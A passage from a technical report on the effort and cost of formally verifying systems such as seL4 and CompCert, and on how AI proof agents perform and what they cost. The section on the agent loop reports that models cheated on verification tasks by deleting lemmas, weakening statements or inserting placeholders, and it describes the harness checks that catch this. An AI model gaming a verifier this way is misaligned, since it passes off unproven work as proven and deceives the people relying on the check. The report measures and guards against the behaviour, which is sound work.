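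Theorem Labs shows the spread only in a chart, with an axis that runs to 12,000 lines per person-year and labels on four points: seL4, CertiKOS, and an original and an extended CompCert. It lists no values for individual projects. The developers' own figures put all four below the median:

| Project | Lines of code per person-year |
|---|---|
| seL4, with frameworks and specifications | 370 |
| seL4, kernel proofs only | 680 |
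| CertiKOS | 1,600 |
| CompCert, 2009 | 2,000 |
| CompCert, 2014 | 2,500 |

At least half the entries must be at or above the median, so either the unlabeled projects went faster or the survey counted some of these projects differently. Counting CompCert in equivalent lines of Java, for instance, would move it from just below the median to near the top of the chart. The company warns that differences in domain and proof assistant make the median uncertain.

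The survey's second rule also biases the sample toward higher productivity, because teams that give up are less likely to publish their numbers than teams that finish. The UCLA group, which published its numbers despite leaving its proofs of a secure Unix unfinished, is a rare exception. The median is therefore a reasonable guess at how fast specialists worked on projects that succeeded, but for a project like seL4 it would be too optimistic by a factor of about four to seven.

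### How projects cut the bill before language models

Solver-based tools automated many of the small steps that Rocq and Isabelle users wrote by hand. Heiser compares seL4 with Ironclad, a system verified in Dafny. Ironclad has 33,000 lines of proof for 7,000 lines of code and 3,500 of specification, or 9.5 lines of proof per line of specification, compared with seL4's 34. After adjusting for size, he estimates a possible fivefold saving, but he doesn't treat it as a prediction because he has data on so few systems. His data also include SeKVM, which was verified by hand in Rocq with about 14 lines of proof per line of specification, so part of Ironclad's advantage may come from the kind of system it is.

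Solvers also could not do all of the proof work. The IronFleet researchers found that their tools filled in many low-level steps but still needed considerable help from the developer. With automatic solvers, Leroy's group could prove many of the lemmas about CompCert's memory model, but not all. Leroy judged fully automatic verification of a compiler like CompCert infeasible at the time. In 2025 Heiser still thought solvers had almost no chance of soon verifying something as complex as seL4.

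Some teams therefore changed the system to suit the solver. Before the AI-assisted proof of xv6, another group redesigned the kernel's interface so that a solver could reason about it, which spared them most of the manual proof. A team can save labor this way only if it is free to change what the software does. Heiser says every kernel he has seen presented as similar to seL4 but simpler had given up some generality or performance.

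Another way to save labor is to check an algorithm's result each time it runs instead of proving the algorithm correct. The clearest measurement of the savings comes from register allocation in CompCert, which Leroy and his colleagues did four ways. The difficult part is deciding which variables can share a register, which programs usually do with elaborate heuristics.

| What the team proved | Lines | Can compilation fail? |
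|---|---|---|
| The whole allocation algorithm | 12,000 | No |
| A simplified engine that takes advice from unverified heuristics | 2,800 | No |
| A checker for the assignment of registers, and the surrounding steps | 2,600 | Yes |
| A checker that compares the code before and after allocation | 800 | Yes |

The 800-line checker works with any allocator, including ones more sophisticated than the algorithm that took 12,000 lines to verify. If the allocator makes a mistake, the checker rejects the result and the compiler stops with an error instead of producing wrong code. Leroy accepts this weaker guarantee throughout. By his definition, a compiler that rejected every program would count as verified, and he relies on ordinary testing to show that CompCert compiles the programs people want.

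Leroy saved effort in the same way inside the proofs. To allocate registers, the compiler has to work out the set of variables the program may still read. He proved that this set includes every variable that matters. He did not prove that it is as small as possible, because an oversized set only makes the compiled program slower.

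## How proof effort grows with the size of a system

A rate such as seL4's 680 lines of code per person-year applies to a larger system only if effort grows in proportion to size. The seL4 team's records suggest that effort grows faster, roughly with the square of the size of the specification. The team inferred this from studies it published between 2013 and 2015, which compare the size of specifications with the size of code, the length of proofs with the hours they took, and the size of a lemma's statement with the length of its proof.

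### Specifications and code

Staples, Kolanski and colleagues (2013), in *Formal specifications better than function points for code sizing*, compared seL4's specifications with its code one system call at a time. For each call, they counted only the lines that the call uses. Klein and colleagues report that both the abstract and the executable specification have a linear relationship with the C code, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.95, so a call with twice as much specification has about twice as much C.

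The same study tried function points, a standard way to estimate the size of software from its requirements. seL4 has no requirements document, so the researchers counted function points from the user manual. The counts had almost no relation to the size of the C code (correlation 0.19, which could be chance). A manager would therefore have to wait for the formal specification to get a usable estimate.

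### Lines of proof and weeks of work

*Productivity for proof engineering* (Staples, Jeffery and colleagues, 2014) compares length with effort in person-weeks for six proofs and three specifications connected with seL4. A straight line fits the nine points with an R² of 0.914, so it accounts for about 91% of the variation in effort.

The researchers also looked at 24 contributions by individuals, comparing the total number of lines each person had changed in the project's repository with the effort that person reported. The relation was again linear, with an R² of 0.93, but the slope was quite different. Some difference is expected, because a line rewritten three times counts three times in the repository total and once in the finished proof.

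### Statements of lemmas and their proofs

The quadratic relation comes from Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*. They measured 15,018 lemmas, with about 215,000 lines of proof, from four parts of the seL4 work and two other Isabelle projects.

Matichuk (2018), in *Automation for Proof Engineering*, explains the measures. The size of a proof is the number of lines needed to state and prove the lemma and every earlier lemma it relies on. Each line counts once, and lemmas from outside libraries don't count. The size of a statement is the number of distinct definitions it uses, directly or through other definitions. For example, the insertion sort theorem in Rocq has size five, leaving aside basic notions such as lists and integers. It mentions the sort, "in order" and "permutation", the sort uses insert,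 and permutation uses a function that counts occurrences.

That count can be misleading. Matichuk gives the example of the statement "C or not C", which is true whatever C means. If C rests on 300 definitions, the statement has a size of about 300, although its proof uses none of them. Proof engineers write many lemmas that are more specific than they need to be, partly because Isabelle's automation works better on them. Matichuk therefore also used an "idealized" size, which leaves out definitions the proof doesn't use. He then fitted a quadratic curve to each project's lemmas.

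| Project | What it proves | Idealized size of main theorem | Lines of proof | R², raw size | R², idealized size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AInvs | Invariants of seL4's abstract specification | 949 | 32,214 | 0.845 | 0.937 |
| Refine | seL4's executable specification refines the abstract one | 1,746 | 67,856 | 0.724 | 0.799 |
| Access | Integrity of seL4 | 1,083 | 8,116 | 0.735 | 0.889 |
| InfoFlow | Confidentiality of seL4 | 1,323 | 19,579 | 0.154 | 0.730 |
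| JinjaThreads | Properties of a Java-like language and its compiler | 453 | 39,821 | 0.457 | 0.694 |
| SATSolverVerification | Correctness of programs that solve logical formulas | 57 | 21,788 | 0.798 | 0.802 |

The idealized size matters most for the confidentiality proof, where many lemmas mention large parts of the kernel that their proofs never use. There is hardly any relation with the raw size.

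The curves also differ widely between projects. The integrity theorem rests on 19 times as many definitions as the theorem about logic solvers, yet its proof is less than half as long. The integrity proof takes the earlier seL4 proofs as given, so their lines aren't counted. The coefficient of the squared term ranges from 0.006 to 4.1. Matichuk's result therefore describes how proofs grow within a project, and a curve from one project cannot predict proof size in another. The 15,018 lemmas are also not independent data points, because the total for a large lemma includes the smaller lemmas under it. The study has only six cases that show how whole systems scale, and four of them are from seL4.

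### The wider check

Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues, in *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, repeated the analysis on a public library of Isabelle proofs, which had 215 articles in April 2015. With the idealized size, the quadratic curve had an R² above 0.7 for 50 articles and between 0.5 and 0.7 for another 50. The remaining articles, about half, had an R² below 0.5 or too few lemmas to fit a curve.

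The best fits were mainly software verification projects, which supports using the relation for software. The measure can fail, as it does for one large article that formalizes a language for describing concurrent processes. Nearly every lemma in it mentions the definition of the whole language, so most of the statements have the same size, whether their proofs are long or short. Blanchette and colleagues concluded that statement size alone cannot predict proof length, though it might be useful as part of a better measure.

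Software that relies on difficult mathematics may not follow the pattern either. According to *Verifying Numerical Methods with Isabelle/HOL* (2025), the effort of verifying programs such as gradient descent depends more on the mathematics of why the method converges than on program size. Matichuk gives the extreme case of a tiny program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. Proving that it never finds one is at least as hard as proving the theorem.

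### What follows for a system ten times larger

If proof length grows with the square of specification size, and hours grow linearly with proof length, then effort grows with the square of specification size. Since code size grows linearly with specification size, effort would also grow with the square of code size.

Before anyone had measured it, the seL4 team suspected that proof size grows roughly with the square of code size. Matichuk's explanation is that proving *n* properties over *k* lines of code takes about *n* × *k* lines of proof. A kernel twice the size tends to have twice as many invariants and twice as much code that could break them, so there are four times as many combinations to check.

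The table below applies this to seL4's two kernel proofs, which took 11 person-years, not counting the frameworks. The last column shows what the effort would be if it grew only in proportion to size.

| Size | Lines of C | Lines of specification | Lines of proof | Person-years, square law | Person-years, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 7,500 | 4,900 | 165,000 | 11 | 11 |
| Twice seL4 | 15,000 | 9,800 | 660,000 | 44 | 22 |
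| Ten times seL4 | 75,000 | 49,000 | 16.5 million | 1,100 | 110 |

At ten times the size, the project would take a hundred people eleven years. Using a fixed rate, such as Theorem Labs' median, means assuming that labor grows in proportion to size, so the estimate will be too low for systems much larger than those in the survey and too high for small ones.

Matichuk's curve for the seL4 invariants gives a similar result. It estimates the length of a proof as 0.04325*x*² − 4.399*x* + 100.4 lines, where *x* is the idealized size of the statement. For the main theorem, where *x* is 949, it gives about 34,900 lines, 8% more than the team wrote. For a statement ten times as large, it gives 3.85 million lines, 110 times as many. At 15,000 lines per person-year, this part of the work would grow from 2.3 person-years to 257. This is a long extrapolation, because no statement in the study comes close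 to that size.

The reasoning also has a gap, because the code study measured specifications in lines, while the lemma study measured statements by the definitions they depend on. Klein and colleagues say that someone still has to show that the two measures correlate.

### Why proof-to-code ratios mislead

On his blog microkerneldude, Heiser argues against using the proof-to-code ratio to compare verification projects. He starts from a table in a peer-reviewed paper, which he does not name, that gave seL4 20 lines of proof per line of code and newer systems as few as 5, implying that verification had become several times more efficient. But the ratio depends on how much the specification demands, as the sorting example shows, and comparing ratios makes sense only if proof and code grow in proportion. Heiser likens the comparison to dividing the surface gravity of planets by their diameter.

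His replacement table gives the sizes themselves, in thousands of lines. It adds two systems that he doesn't name, called X and Y here, which are written in the programming language Rust and verified with Verus. The last column, added here, is the proof size divided by the square of the specification size. This ratio would be the same for every system if the square law held with a single constant.

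| System | Type of tool | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof ÷ code | Proof ÷ specification | Proof ÷ specification² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Proof assistant | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 34 | 6.9 |
| CertiKOS | Proof assistant | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 68 | 48 |
| SeKVM | Proof assistant | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 14 | 8.3 |
| Ironclad | Solver | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 2.7 |
| X | Solver | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 10 | 8.3 | 14 |
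| Y | Solver | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 2.1 |

The effect of size is clearest for SeKVM. If a proof has *cS*² lines for a specification of *S* lines, then it has *cS* lines per line of specification, so the ratio rises with the size of the system even when the team is equally productive. With seL4's constant, SeKVM's 1,700-line specification should need about 12 lines of proof per line, and it has 14. By the simple ratios, SeKVM's proof is two to three times smaller than seL4's, nearly all because SeKVM is a smaller system.

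The figures in the last column depend heavily on what counts as specification, because the calculation squares the number of specification lines. CertiKOS's figure is 48, seven times seL4's, but it falls to 3.4, half of seL4's, with its developers' much higher count of specification lines.

X doesn't fit the pattern of the other solver-based systems, and Heiser suspects that this is because it is so small. A quadratic formula also has linear and constant terms, which matter little for a large system but can account for most of the effort in a small one. For the two larger solver-based systems, the last column suggests a saving of 2.5 to 4 times over seL4 and SeKVM, somewhat less than the factor of five that Heiser read off his graph. Six systems are too few to tell which figure is right, and they can't be used to predict the effort for systems built by AI agents, such as xv6.

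### What splitting a system would save

If effort grows with the square of the specification's size, dividing a system into parts should reduce the effort needed to verify it. In Heiser's derivation, verifying a whole system with a specification of size *S* takes effort *V* = *cS*². If the system is split into *k* modules, each with a specification of size *S*/*k*, verifying one module takes *c*(*S*/*k*)², or *V*/*k*², and verifying all *k* takes *V*/*k*.

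Ten independent modules, each the size of seL4, would therefore take 110 person-years instead of 1,100. Heiser calls the argument vastly oversimplified. Real modules differ in size, someone has to prove that they work together, and their specifications are together longer than a specification of the whole system, because each must include what its module requires from the others.

If each module needs an interface description of size *i* on top of its share of the specification, the total effort becomes *kc*(*S*/*k* + *i*)². With 500-line interfaces, the ten modules take about 134 person-years, before any work on combining them. Effort is lowest when *k* = *S*/*i*, where each module's own specification is as long as its interface, and the total is then 4*cSi*. This is proportional to *S* if interface size is fixed, so good modularity could in principle turn quadratic growth into linear growth.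 The formula leaves out the fixed overhead that probably makes X look labor-intensive, so it will exaggerate the savings from very small modules.

CompCert, whose passes are proved separately, is a real example of such a system. Between 2009 and 2014 its specification grew by a factor of 1.9. Under the square law, the proof would have grown by a factor of 3.6, but it grew by a factor of only 2.4, and total effort doubled. Part of the growth came from supporting more processors, which reused earlier proofs, so this is only rough evidence that proving the passes separately kept the effort down.

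Heiser thinks modularity is unlikely to reduce the effort of verifying seL4. Its invariants, such as those behind memory reuse, describe the kernel as a whole, and each operation changes data structures that others depend on, so a proof about one operation must account for the others. Separating the operations would mean redesigning the kernel, which in Heiser's experience reduces generality or performance.

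The software on top of the kernel is easier to split, because seL4 keeps components apart and controls how they communicate. Klein and colleagues describe how Boeing used this in an autonomous helicopter. The designers put critical functions such as flight planning in separate components from an unverified copy of Linux, and concentrated formal analysis on the parts most open to attack. In a test, professional attackers started with full control of Linux and failed to break out of it, which is some evidence that the isolation works in practice. With this isolation, a large system does not need a proof of every line, although the unverified parts may still malfunction inside their own components.

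### How far the square law can be trusted

Nearly all the evidence comes from one team's work on the seL4 kernel in the Isabelle proof assistant. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the links between specification and code, and between proof length and effort, have little support outside seL4. The quadratic relation has wider support, but researchers have not agreed on its constant. Matichuk measured only Isabelle proofs, and Heiser expects solver-based tools to follow the same curve because that seems intuitive to him.

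The studies also measure the final specification, which a project leader doesn't have at the start, and the idealized size can be calculated only from a finished proof. Klein and colleagues suggest that an engineer could get close by striking out definitions that obviously don't matter, and that a project could update its estimate as it goes. They also want more large projects to record their effort in detail. The latest news on *Proof Measurement and Estimation*, the Trustworthy Systems group's page for this research, dates from June 2015, and *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) still relies on the 2015 study for its claim that proofs grow quadratically.

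People wrote all the proofs in these studies, so the relation between lines of proof and working time is the finding least likely to carry over to AI. The seL4 team's figures for lines per person-year don't apply to the agents that wrote the xv6 proof, which worked at a different pace. The quadratic growth arises because every operation must preserve every invariant, which is true whoever writes the proof. A larger system might therefore still need disproportionately more proof, with the cost going to computing time instead of salaries. But if agents also have to discover the invariants, or if people still have to supply them, human effort could grow with the size of the system too, and the seL4 records can't be used to estimate how fast.

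## How AI agents write proofs, and how often they succeed on real code

A proof agent is a language model that writes a proof, runs the checker, reads the errors and tries again. It fills in the proof steps once someone has stated what to prove. By the end of 2025 the best agents could prove most individual lemmas in several verified systems, at an average of about $14 each. They did much worse when they also had to find the intermediate lemmas or invariants in a hard project.

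### The agent's loop

Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, built a simple agent for Rocq called Aria. A driver program deletes the existing proof of a lemma, keeps the statement, and hands the lemma to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding tool running the model Claude Opus 4.7. The process then goes as follows:

```
repeat up to 30 times:
  the agent reads the source files and writes a proof
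  the harness rejects forbidden edits
  Rocq checks the proof one step at a time
  if Rocq accepts every step, stop
  otherwise send back the line, the error and the open goal
```

The harness is the ordinary program that surrounds the model. The prompt it gives the model contains little more than the lemma's name, so the agent has to open the file and find the statement, the definitions and the earlier lemmas it can use. Kan and colleagues found in the logs that the agent usually looks for a similar lemma nearby and adapts its proof, much as a person would. The agent then writes a sequence of tactics, which are commands that turn the current goal into simpler ones.

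Suppose the lemma is that "P and Q" implies "Q and P". The agent splits the assumption into two facts, P and Q, and the goal into two goals, Q and P. If it then tries to use P to prove Q, Rocq stops there. The harness reports the failed line, Rocq's error message and the goal still to be proved, Q, to the agent.

Each retry continues the same conversation, so the agent can see its earlier attempts. After at most six lemmas the harness starts a new conversation, because a long history slows the model down. It also stops any tactic that runs longer than 300 seconds, since some tactics never finish.

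An agent that can edit the file could delete the lemma or weaken its statement, and Rocq would accept what remained. Aria's harness therefore bans placeholders and new axioms and checks that the original lemma is still there. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models cheat in Verus, the solver-based verifier for Rust. Without a tool that detects forbidden changes, Claude Sonnet 4 cheated on 14% of tasks, Sonnet 4.5 on 7% and GPT-5 on 2%. With the tool, all three rates fell below 1.5%.

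Agents use the same loop in Verus, but its errors are harder to diagnose because the agent has to work out which hint the solver needs. Models often guess and add unnecessary hints. Sonnet 4.5 ran Verus about ten times per task, and its successful proofs added a median of 24 lines, compared with 9 for human proofs of the same functions.

### From predicting one step to handing over the lemma

Early learned provers predicted one tactic at a time. A model proposed a tactic for the current goal, the proof assistant ran it, and a search procedure decided which of the resulting goals to pursue. Baldur, a 2023 system for Isabelle, used a language model to write the whole proof at once and repair it if the checker rejected it. Other systems added retrieval, which finds relevant lemmas or similar proofs and puts them in the prompt.

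Kan and colleagues list the results of earlier systems for Rocq, including these:

| System | Year | Theorems attempted | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTactic | 2019 | 13,137 | 12.2% |
| Proverbot9001 | 2020 | 501, from CompCert | 19.4% |
| PALM | 2024 | 10,842 | 40.4% |
| COPRA | 2024 | 118, from CompCert | 48.3% |
| Rango | 2025 | 10,396 | 32.0% |
| Cobblestone | 2026 | 100 | 48% |

The samples differ, so the table cannot rank the systems, but none of them proved half of its theorems.

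Some systems still search for a proof step by step. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an elaborate one for Isabelle. It uses small models trained to propose the next step from the current goal. When Isabelle rejects a step, a program tries to repair it by swapping in another tactic or a lemma with a similar name. Tools that search for counterexamples discard new goals they find to be false, and the search ranks the rest by the model's probabilities. If the search ends without success, Sledgehammer, Isabelle's link to automatic provers, tries to finish the proof.

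General coding agents don't use most of this machinery. Yang and colleagues tested whether the machinery helps by running the same models in an off-the-shelf coding agent with a short prompt and in a custom agent. In the custom agent, a planner chose among more than 16 specialized helpers for tasks such as induction or arithmetic.

| Model | Off-the-shelf coding agent | Custom agent |
|---|---|---|
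| o4-mini | 17% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | not run |

The custom agent helped the weaker models but held back the stronger ones, partly because it limited each task to 20 minutes or 20 steps. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 found the right proof after the time limit had passed, whereas with the ordinary coding agent it finished in two and a half minutes. The custom agent also forced the model to fix one error at a time instead of letting it rewrite the whole proof. Kan and colleagues conclude that a fixed proof strategy is unnecessary. This seems right for the strongest models, but it doesn't apply to the small ones that a company might want to run on its own machines.

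### Scores on existing proof bases

The table gives the main results on real verification projects. Each test removes a human-written proof, keeps the statement, and asks the system for a new proof.

| Proof base | Model and source | Sample | Budget | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (Isabelle) | Fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 660 theorems | 256 attempts each | 51.7% |
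| seL4 (Isabelle) | Small fine-tuned models with search, He and colleagues, 2026 | FVEL benchmark | Tree search, then Sledgehammer | up to 77.6% |
| Eight Rust systems (Verus) | Claude Opus 4.5, Yang and colleagues, 2025 | 849 functions and lemmas | One run; the agent decides when to stop | 94% |
| Iris core (Rocq) | Claude Opus 4.7, Kan and colleagues, 2026 | 4,257 lemmas | 30 retries | 100% |
| RustBelt libraries (Rocq) | Same | 217 lemmas | 30 retries | 100% |
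| reglang (Rocq) | Same | 318 lemmas | 30 retries | 100% |

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) selected the 660 seL4 theorems for *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* by taking one theory file from each of the project's ten categories of proof, usually the first file that the seL4 documentation marks as important. They attempted every theorem in those files. The first five attempts per theorem proved 37% of them, and the next 59 raised that only to 46%. The success rate was 28% for the file about C code and 43% for the one about confidentiality.

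The 51.7% is less impressive than it looks. The model received the definitions and lemmas used in the human proof, so it didn't have to search for them, and the 341 proofs it found contain only 670 steps, about two each. In a separate test on 105 theorems about invariants, the base model proved one. Training on other seL4 proofs raised that to 24, and adding the relevant definitions and lemmas raised it to 57.

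He et al. used the FVEL benchmark, on which an earlier system had proved 88 of 1,077 test theorems. They report that working with their tool reduced experts' effort by 71.1% on average, counting only the effort of writing proofs.

Many verification projects depend on Iris, a logic for reasoning about concurrent programs that share memory. A person may need hours or days to prove one of its lemmas. Aria proved 79% of the core lemmas on its first attempt, and the average lemma took a little over five minutes. The hardest took 4.7 hours, and one lemma needed 28 of the 30 allowed retries. On reglang, a library about regular languages, Rango had proved only about one theorem in eight.

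A model may have seen these proofs in training, since they are all public. Kan and colleagues respond that Aria's proofs differ from the originals, except in trivial one-line cases. They also had Aria prove in Lean 72 Iris lemmas that nobody had yet ported, and it proved all of them, 90% on the first attempt. Aria had no Lean proofs of these lemmas to copy, but the model may still have known the arguments from the public Rocq versions.

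Yang and colleagues have better evidence about memorization. One of their eight systems, an operating system called Atmosphere, was not public when they ran their tests. Opus 4.5 proved 93% of the Atmosphere tasks and 94% of all tasks, so memorization probably explains little of the Verus result.

### Why system lemmas were harder, and whether the gap has closed

Language models did well on textbook programs before they did well on real systems. AutoVerus, a 2025 agent built for small programs, proved more than 70% of the tasks in a benchmark of such programs using older models. With o4-mini, it proved 20% of the tasks that Yang and colleagues collected from real systems.

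One reason is the size of the context. Tasks in the textbook benchmarks average 8 to 25 lines of specification, while tasks from real systems average 498. For Anvil Controller, which manages computing clusters, the average is 2,037 lines because the specification describes every transition the whole system can make. The human-written proofs for real systems are also longer, at 54 lines compared with 4 to 29 for textbook tasks, and use 2.6 helper lemmas per task compared with fewer than one.

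The real systems also require different reasoning from the textbook exercises. The exercises concentrate on loops, so researchers trained and tuned their tools to find loop invariants. In the real systems, loop invariants make up less than 2% of the proof text. People spent their effort on induction, on arithmetic over individual bits, and on choosing which facts to give the solver.

*PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) describes a further difficulty with lemmas in the middle of a large proof. They depend on long chains of earlier results in other files, and the right next step depends on which facts are available at that point, so two goals that look alike may need different proofs. Projects also have their own vocabulary, such as seL4's *wp* tactic, which works backward from what should hold after an operation to what must hold before it. When He and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro and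 GPT-5.1 an seL4 theorem whose human proof has three steps, both models misused *wp* or cited lemmas that don't exist, and several rounds of error messages did not help.

Most of the gap has since closed for lemmas that come with a statement and a set of helper lemmas. Sonnet 4.5 proved 92% of the tasks in a set of small Verus programs and 81% of the tasks from real systems. Opus 4.5 proved 94% of the real-system tasks. The Verus and Iris scores don't support the suggestion by Ahn and colleagues that better models alone might not be enough. Their paper reported that coverage of mid-level lemmas in seL4 and in FSCQ, a verified file system, often stays below 30%, but the results it cites used older models.

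Thirty-seven of the 849 Verus tasks were not proved by any combination of model and agent, and 23 of those come from two projects, Anvil Controller and a verified page table. Open models lag on long proofs. Kimi K2.6 matched Opus 4.7 on 40 short Iris lemmas, though it took seven times as long. It often failed on lemmas whose proofs run beyond about fifty lines.

It is still unclear how often current AI agents can prove seL4's theorems, because the seL4 scores come from small or older models. The test that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 failed covered a single theorem and did not include a coding agent like Aria, which can search the project's files for the correct lemma names. Such an agent would probably score much higher than 77.6%, but the Iris and Verus studies did not include seL4.

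### The price of a goal

*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) estimates what seL4's proofs would cost with an agent. It counts about 70,000 proof goals in the verification and about 140,000 distinct goals over the history of the repository. The second count is higher because the seL4 team kept revising definitions and code. Multiplying each count by $12.60, the average cost per problem of an agent called AxProverBase, gives roughly $0.9 million to $1.8 million for the model calls.

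The price comes from other benchmarks, so it assumes that the average seL4 goal is as hard as the average problem in them. Costs vary widely even among verified systems. Opus 4.5 averaged $1.86 per task on a library of logical lemmas and $32.87 on Anvil Controller. The average for seL4 therefore depends on how many of its goals are hard. He et al. note that nearly 40% of the theorems in one seL4 benchmark need only a one-line proof, which would lower the average.

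Sources also disagree about the number of goals. A paper by He and colleagues puts the project at about 20,000 theorems and lemmas, and one by Ahn and colleagues puts it at more than 100,000. One lemma's proof can pass through several goals, which may account for part of the difference between 20,000 and 70,000. If so, multiplying the price of a whole problem by the number of goals overstates the total cost.

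The table below applies several measured prices to three of the counts. The percentage is the success rate at that price.

| Price per goal | What it bought | 20,000 goals | 70,000 goals | 140,000 goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.52 | GPT-5, custom Verus agent, 56% | $10,000 | $36,000 | $73,000 |
| $5.61 | Sonnet 4.5, 81% | $112,000 | $393,000 | $785,000 |
| $12.60 | AxProverBase, other benchmarks | $252,000 | $882,000 | $1.8 million |
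| $13.65 | Opus 4.5, 94% | $273,000 | $956,000 | $1.9 million |
| $52.00 | Opus 4.5 without helper lemmas, 87% | $1.0 million | $3.6 million | $7.3 million |

The estimate by Xu and colleagues is close to what the strongest Verus agent would have cost, but none of these amounts covers a complete proof. AxProverBase proves only 54% of the problems in PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. Even at Opus 4.5's 94% success rate, people would have to prove about 4,200 of the 70,000 goals, and those would be the hard ones. Failures can also be expensive, as when Opus 4.5 used more than $500 on one Anvil Controller task and stopped without a proof. Trying again helps a little. In three of the projects, a second run of Sonnet 4.5 proved about 10% of the tasks that it had failed.

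The calculation also assumes that someone has already written every statement. Yang and colleagues took the 460 tasks whose human proofs use helper lemmas and removed those lemmas, so the agent had to find its own intermediate steps. The average cost rose from $13.65 to the $52 shown in the table, but the two averages cover different tasks, and the 460 come disproportionately from expensive projects. Weighting the original costs by project gives about $15, so removing the lemmas multiplied the cost by about 3.4. Working in the full project instead of a single prepared file also roughly doubled the cost in four small trials, and a fifth trial passed $40 without finishing.

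The agent's bill can be compared only roughly with the cost of human labor. At the seL4 team's 2014 figure of about $139,000 per person-year, the 11 person-years of kernel proof cost about $1.5 million, the same order of magnitude as the agent's bill. The human figure includes the work of finding the invariants and the agent's does not, but the 70,000 goals may include later proofs that the 11 person-years leave out. The difference in elapsed time is larger. At Opus 4.5's average of 15 minutes per task, a hundred agents would work through 70,000 goals in about a week, though they could work in parallel only because each goal is already stated.

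Cost also depends on how the agent interacts with the proof assistant. Every tool call sends the whole conversation to the model again, and most agents make many calls to find their place in the file, because each edit shifts the line numbers below it. Xu and colleagues let the model edit a tree of proof steps where each step shows its open goal. On the problems both agents solved, their agent cost 2.3 to 4.7 times less than Amazon's agent for Isabelle. Aria has no comparable price per lemma because it ran on a flat-rate subscription.

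### What a ready-made library saves

The seL4 team expected its frameworks and libraries to greatly reduce the labor needed for a second kernel. Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, tested whether agents benefit from a library in the same way. Their library, VSCL, formalizes numerical analysis in Lean, including bounds on the rounding errors that build up in matrix multiplication.

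The same agent tried to prove 60 statements from 54 research papers on related topics, attempting each three times with access to the library and three times without. Before the comparison, the statements were grouped by how many substantial library results their proofs could use. A result counted as substantial only if it would take real effort to reconstruct and Mathlib, Lean's main library, had no ready equivalent. All 360 attempts produced accepted proofs, so the trial measures only cost.

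| Usable library results | Statements | Time | Tokens | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | +2.6% | +10.5% | +1.8% |
| One | 20 | −56.8% | −38.8% | −41.7% |
| Two or more | 10 | −61.8% | −56.7% | −59.1% |

A single relevant result in the library cut the agent's time by more than half. Token use fell by less, and it is the better guide to cost because model providers charge by the token (a unit of text). When the library had nothing useful, the agent used about a tenth more tokens, which is consistent with the extra work of searching it.

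The size of the saving depends on how often a library has what the proof needs. In this trial, the library had no usable result for half the statements, even though the researchers chose topics that it covers. A language model judged which results were usable, and only ten statements are in the group with the largest savings. The trial covered mathematics, and savings may differ for systems code because much of what a kernel proof needs is specific to that kernel. The savings also leave out the work of building the library, which has 1.7 million lines.

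The Verus tasks are a second test on systems code. Helper lemmas cut the cost to less than a third, a larger reduction than the library gave, but people had written many of those lemmas specifically for the proofs being tested. A general library would rarely fit the proofs so well.

### What a lemma-level score leaves out

These benchmarks contain only statements that someone has already proved, whereas many statements in an ongoing project are false at first. The seL4 design proof, for example, led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification. An agent working on such a project would spend part of its budget trying to prove false statements.

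Yang and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished file from Atmosphere with ten unproved lemmas. One lemma was that the rest of a list never contains the list's first element, which is false for [1, 1]. After several failed proofs, the model found this counterexample and added the condition that the list has no duplicates. It proposed changes to five lemmas, and the human experts agreed with each one. It finished the file in 12 minutes for $11. This is encouraging, but someone still has to check that the model has not weakened a statement to make it provable.

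Scores on individual lemmas also don't measure whether a model can choose the intermediate lemmas. Opus 4.5's success rate on the 460 tasks fell only from 92% to 87% when it had to find those lemmas itself, which suggests that the strongest model can often break a proof into parts. On Anvil Controller, however, it proved 24 of 58 such tasks, at $96 each. The human proofs for that project rely on long chains of lemmas and on inductive invariants, which are properties that every step of the program preserves.

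These invariants are hard to find because the property you want is often too weak to prove by itself. For example, suppose a program starts with *x* and *y* at zero and, at each step, adds *y* to *x* and then adds 1 to *y*. *x* never becomes negative, but knowing only that *x* is not negative before a step does not rule out a negative *y*, which could make *x* negative afterward. The proof works if you instead claim that neither *x* nor *y* is ever negative. In a real system, the missing part may be a fact about several data structures at once. Yang and colleagues attribute Opus 4.5's failures on Anvil Controller, even with the helper lemmas in place, to the difficulty of finding invariants.

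Invariants took more than half of the effort on seL4's kernel proofs. Kan's Iris agent had every definition and earlier lemma, and Zhang's seL4 model also had the list of facts that the human proof used. Their scores measure the work that remains after people have chosen that material. Yang's group found a similar dependence on human work when it tested Sonnet 4.5 on 17 functions in Atmosphere that had partial human proofs. The model completed 16 of them when it could see the partial proof, and only 6 when it could not.

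## Complete systems verified with AI agents

In 2026 three projects, each run by one or two people, used AI agents to write all the proofs for a complete system. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified the xv6 kernel. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a small JavaScript engine that agents both wrote and verified. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a stack from application software down to a chip design. Estimated from elapsed time, the human labor was at most about 0.6 person-years for xv6 and about 0.1 for each of the others, compared with 20.5 for seL4. But the three projects proved very different things, and the figures exclude the years their leaders had already spent learning the field.

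### The theorem about xv6

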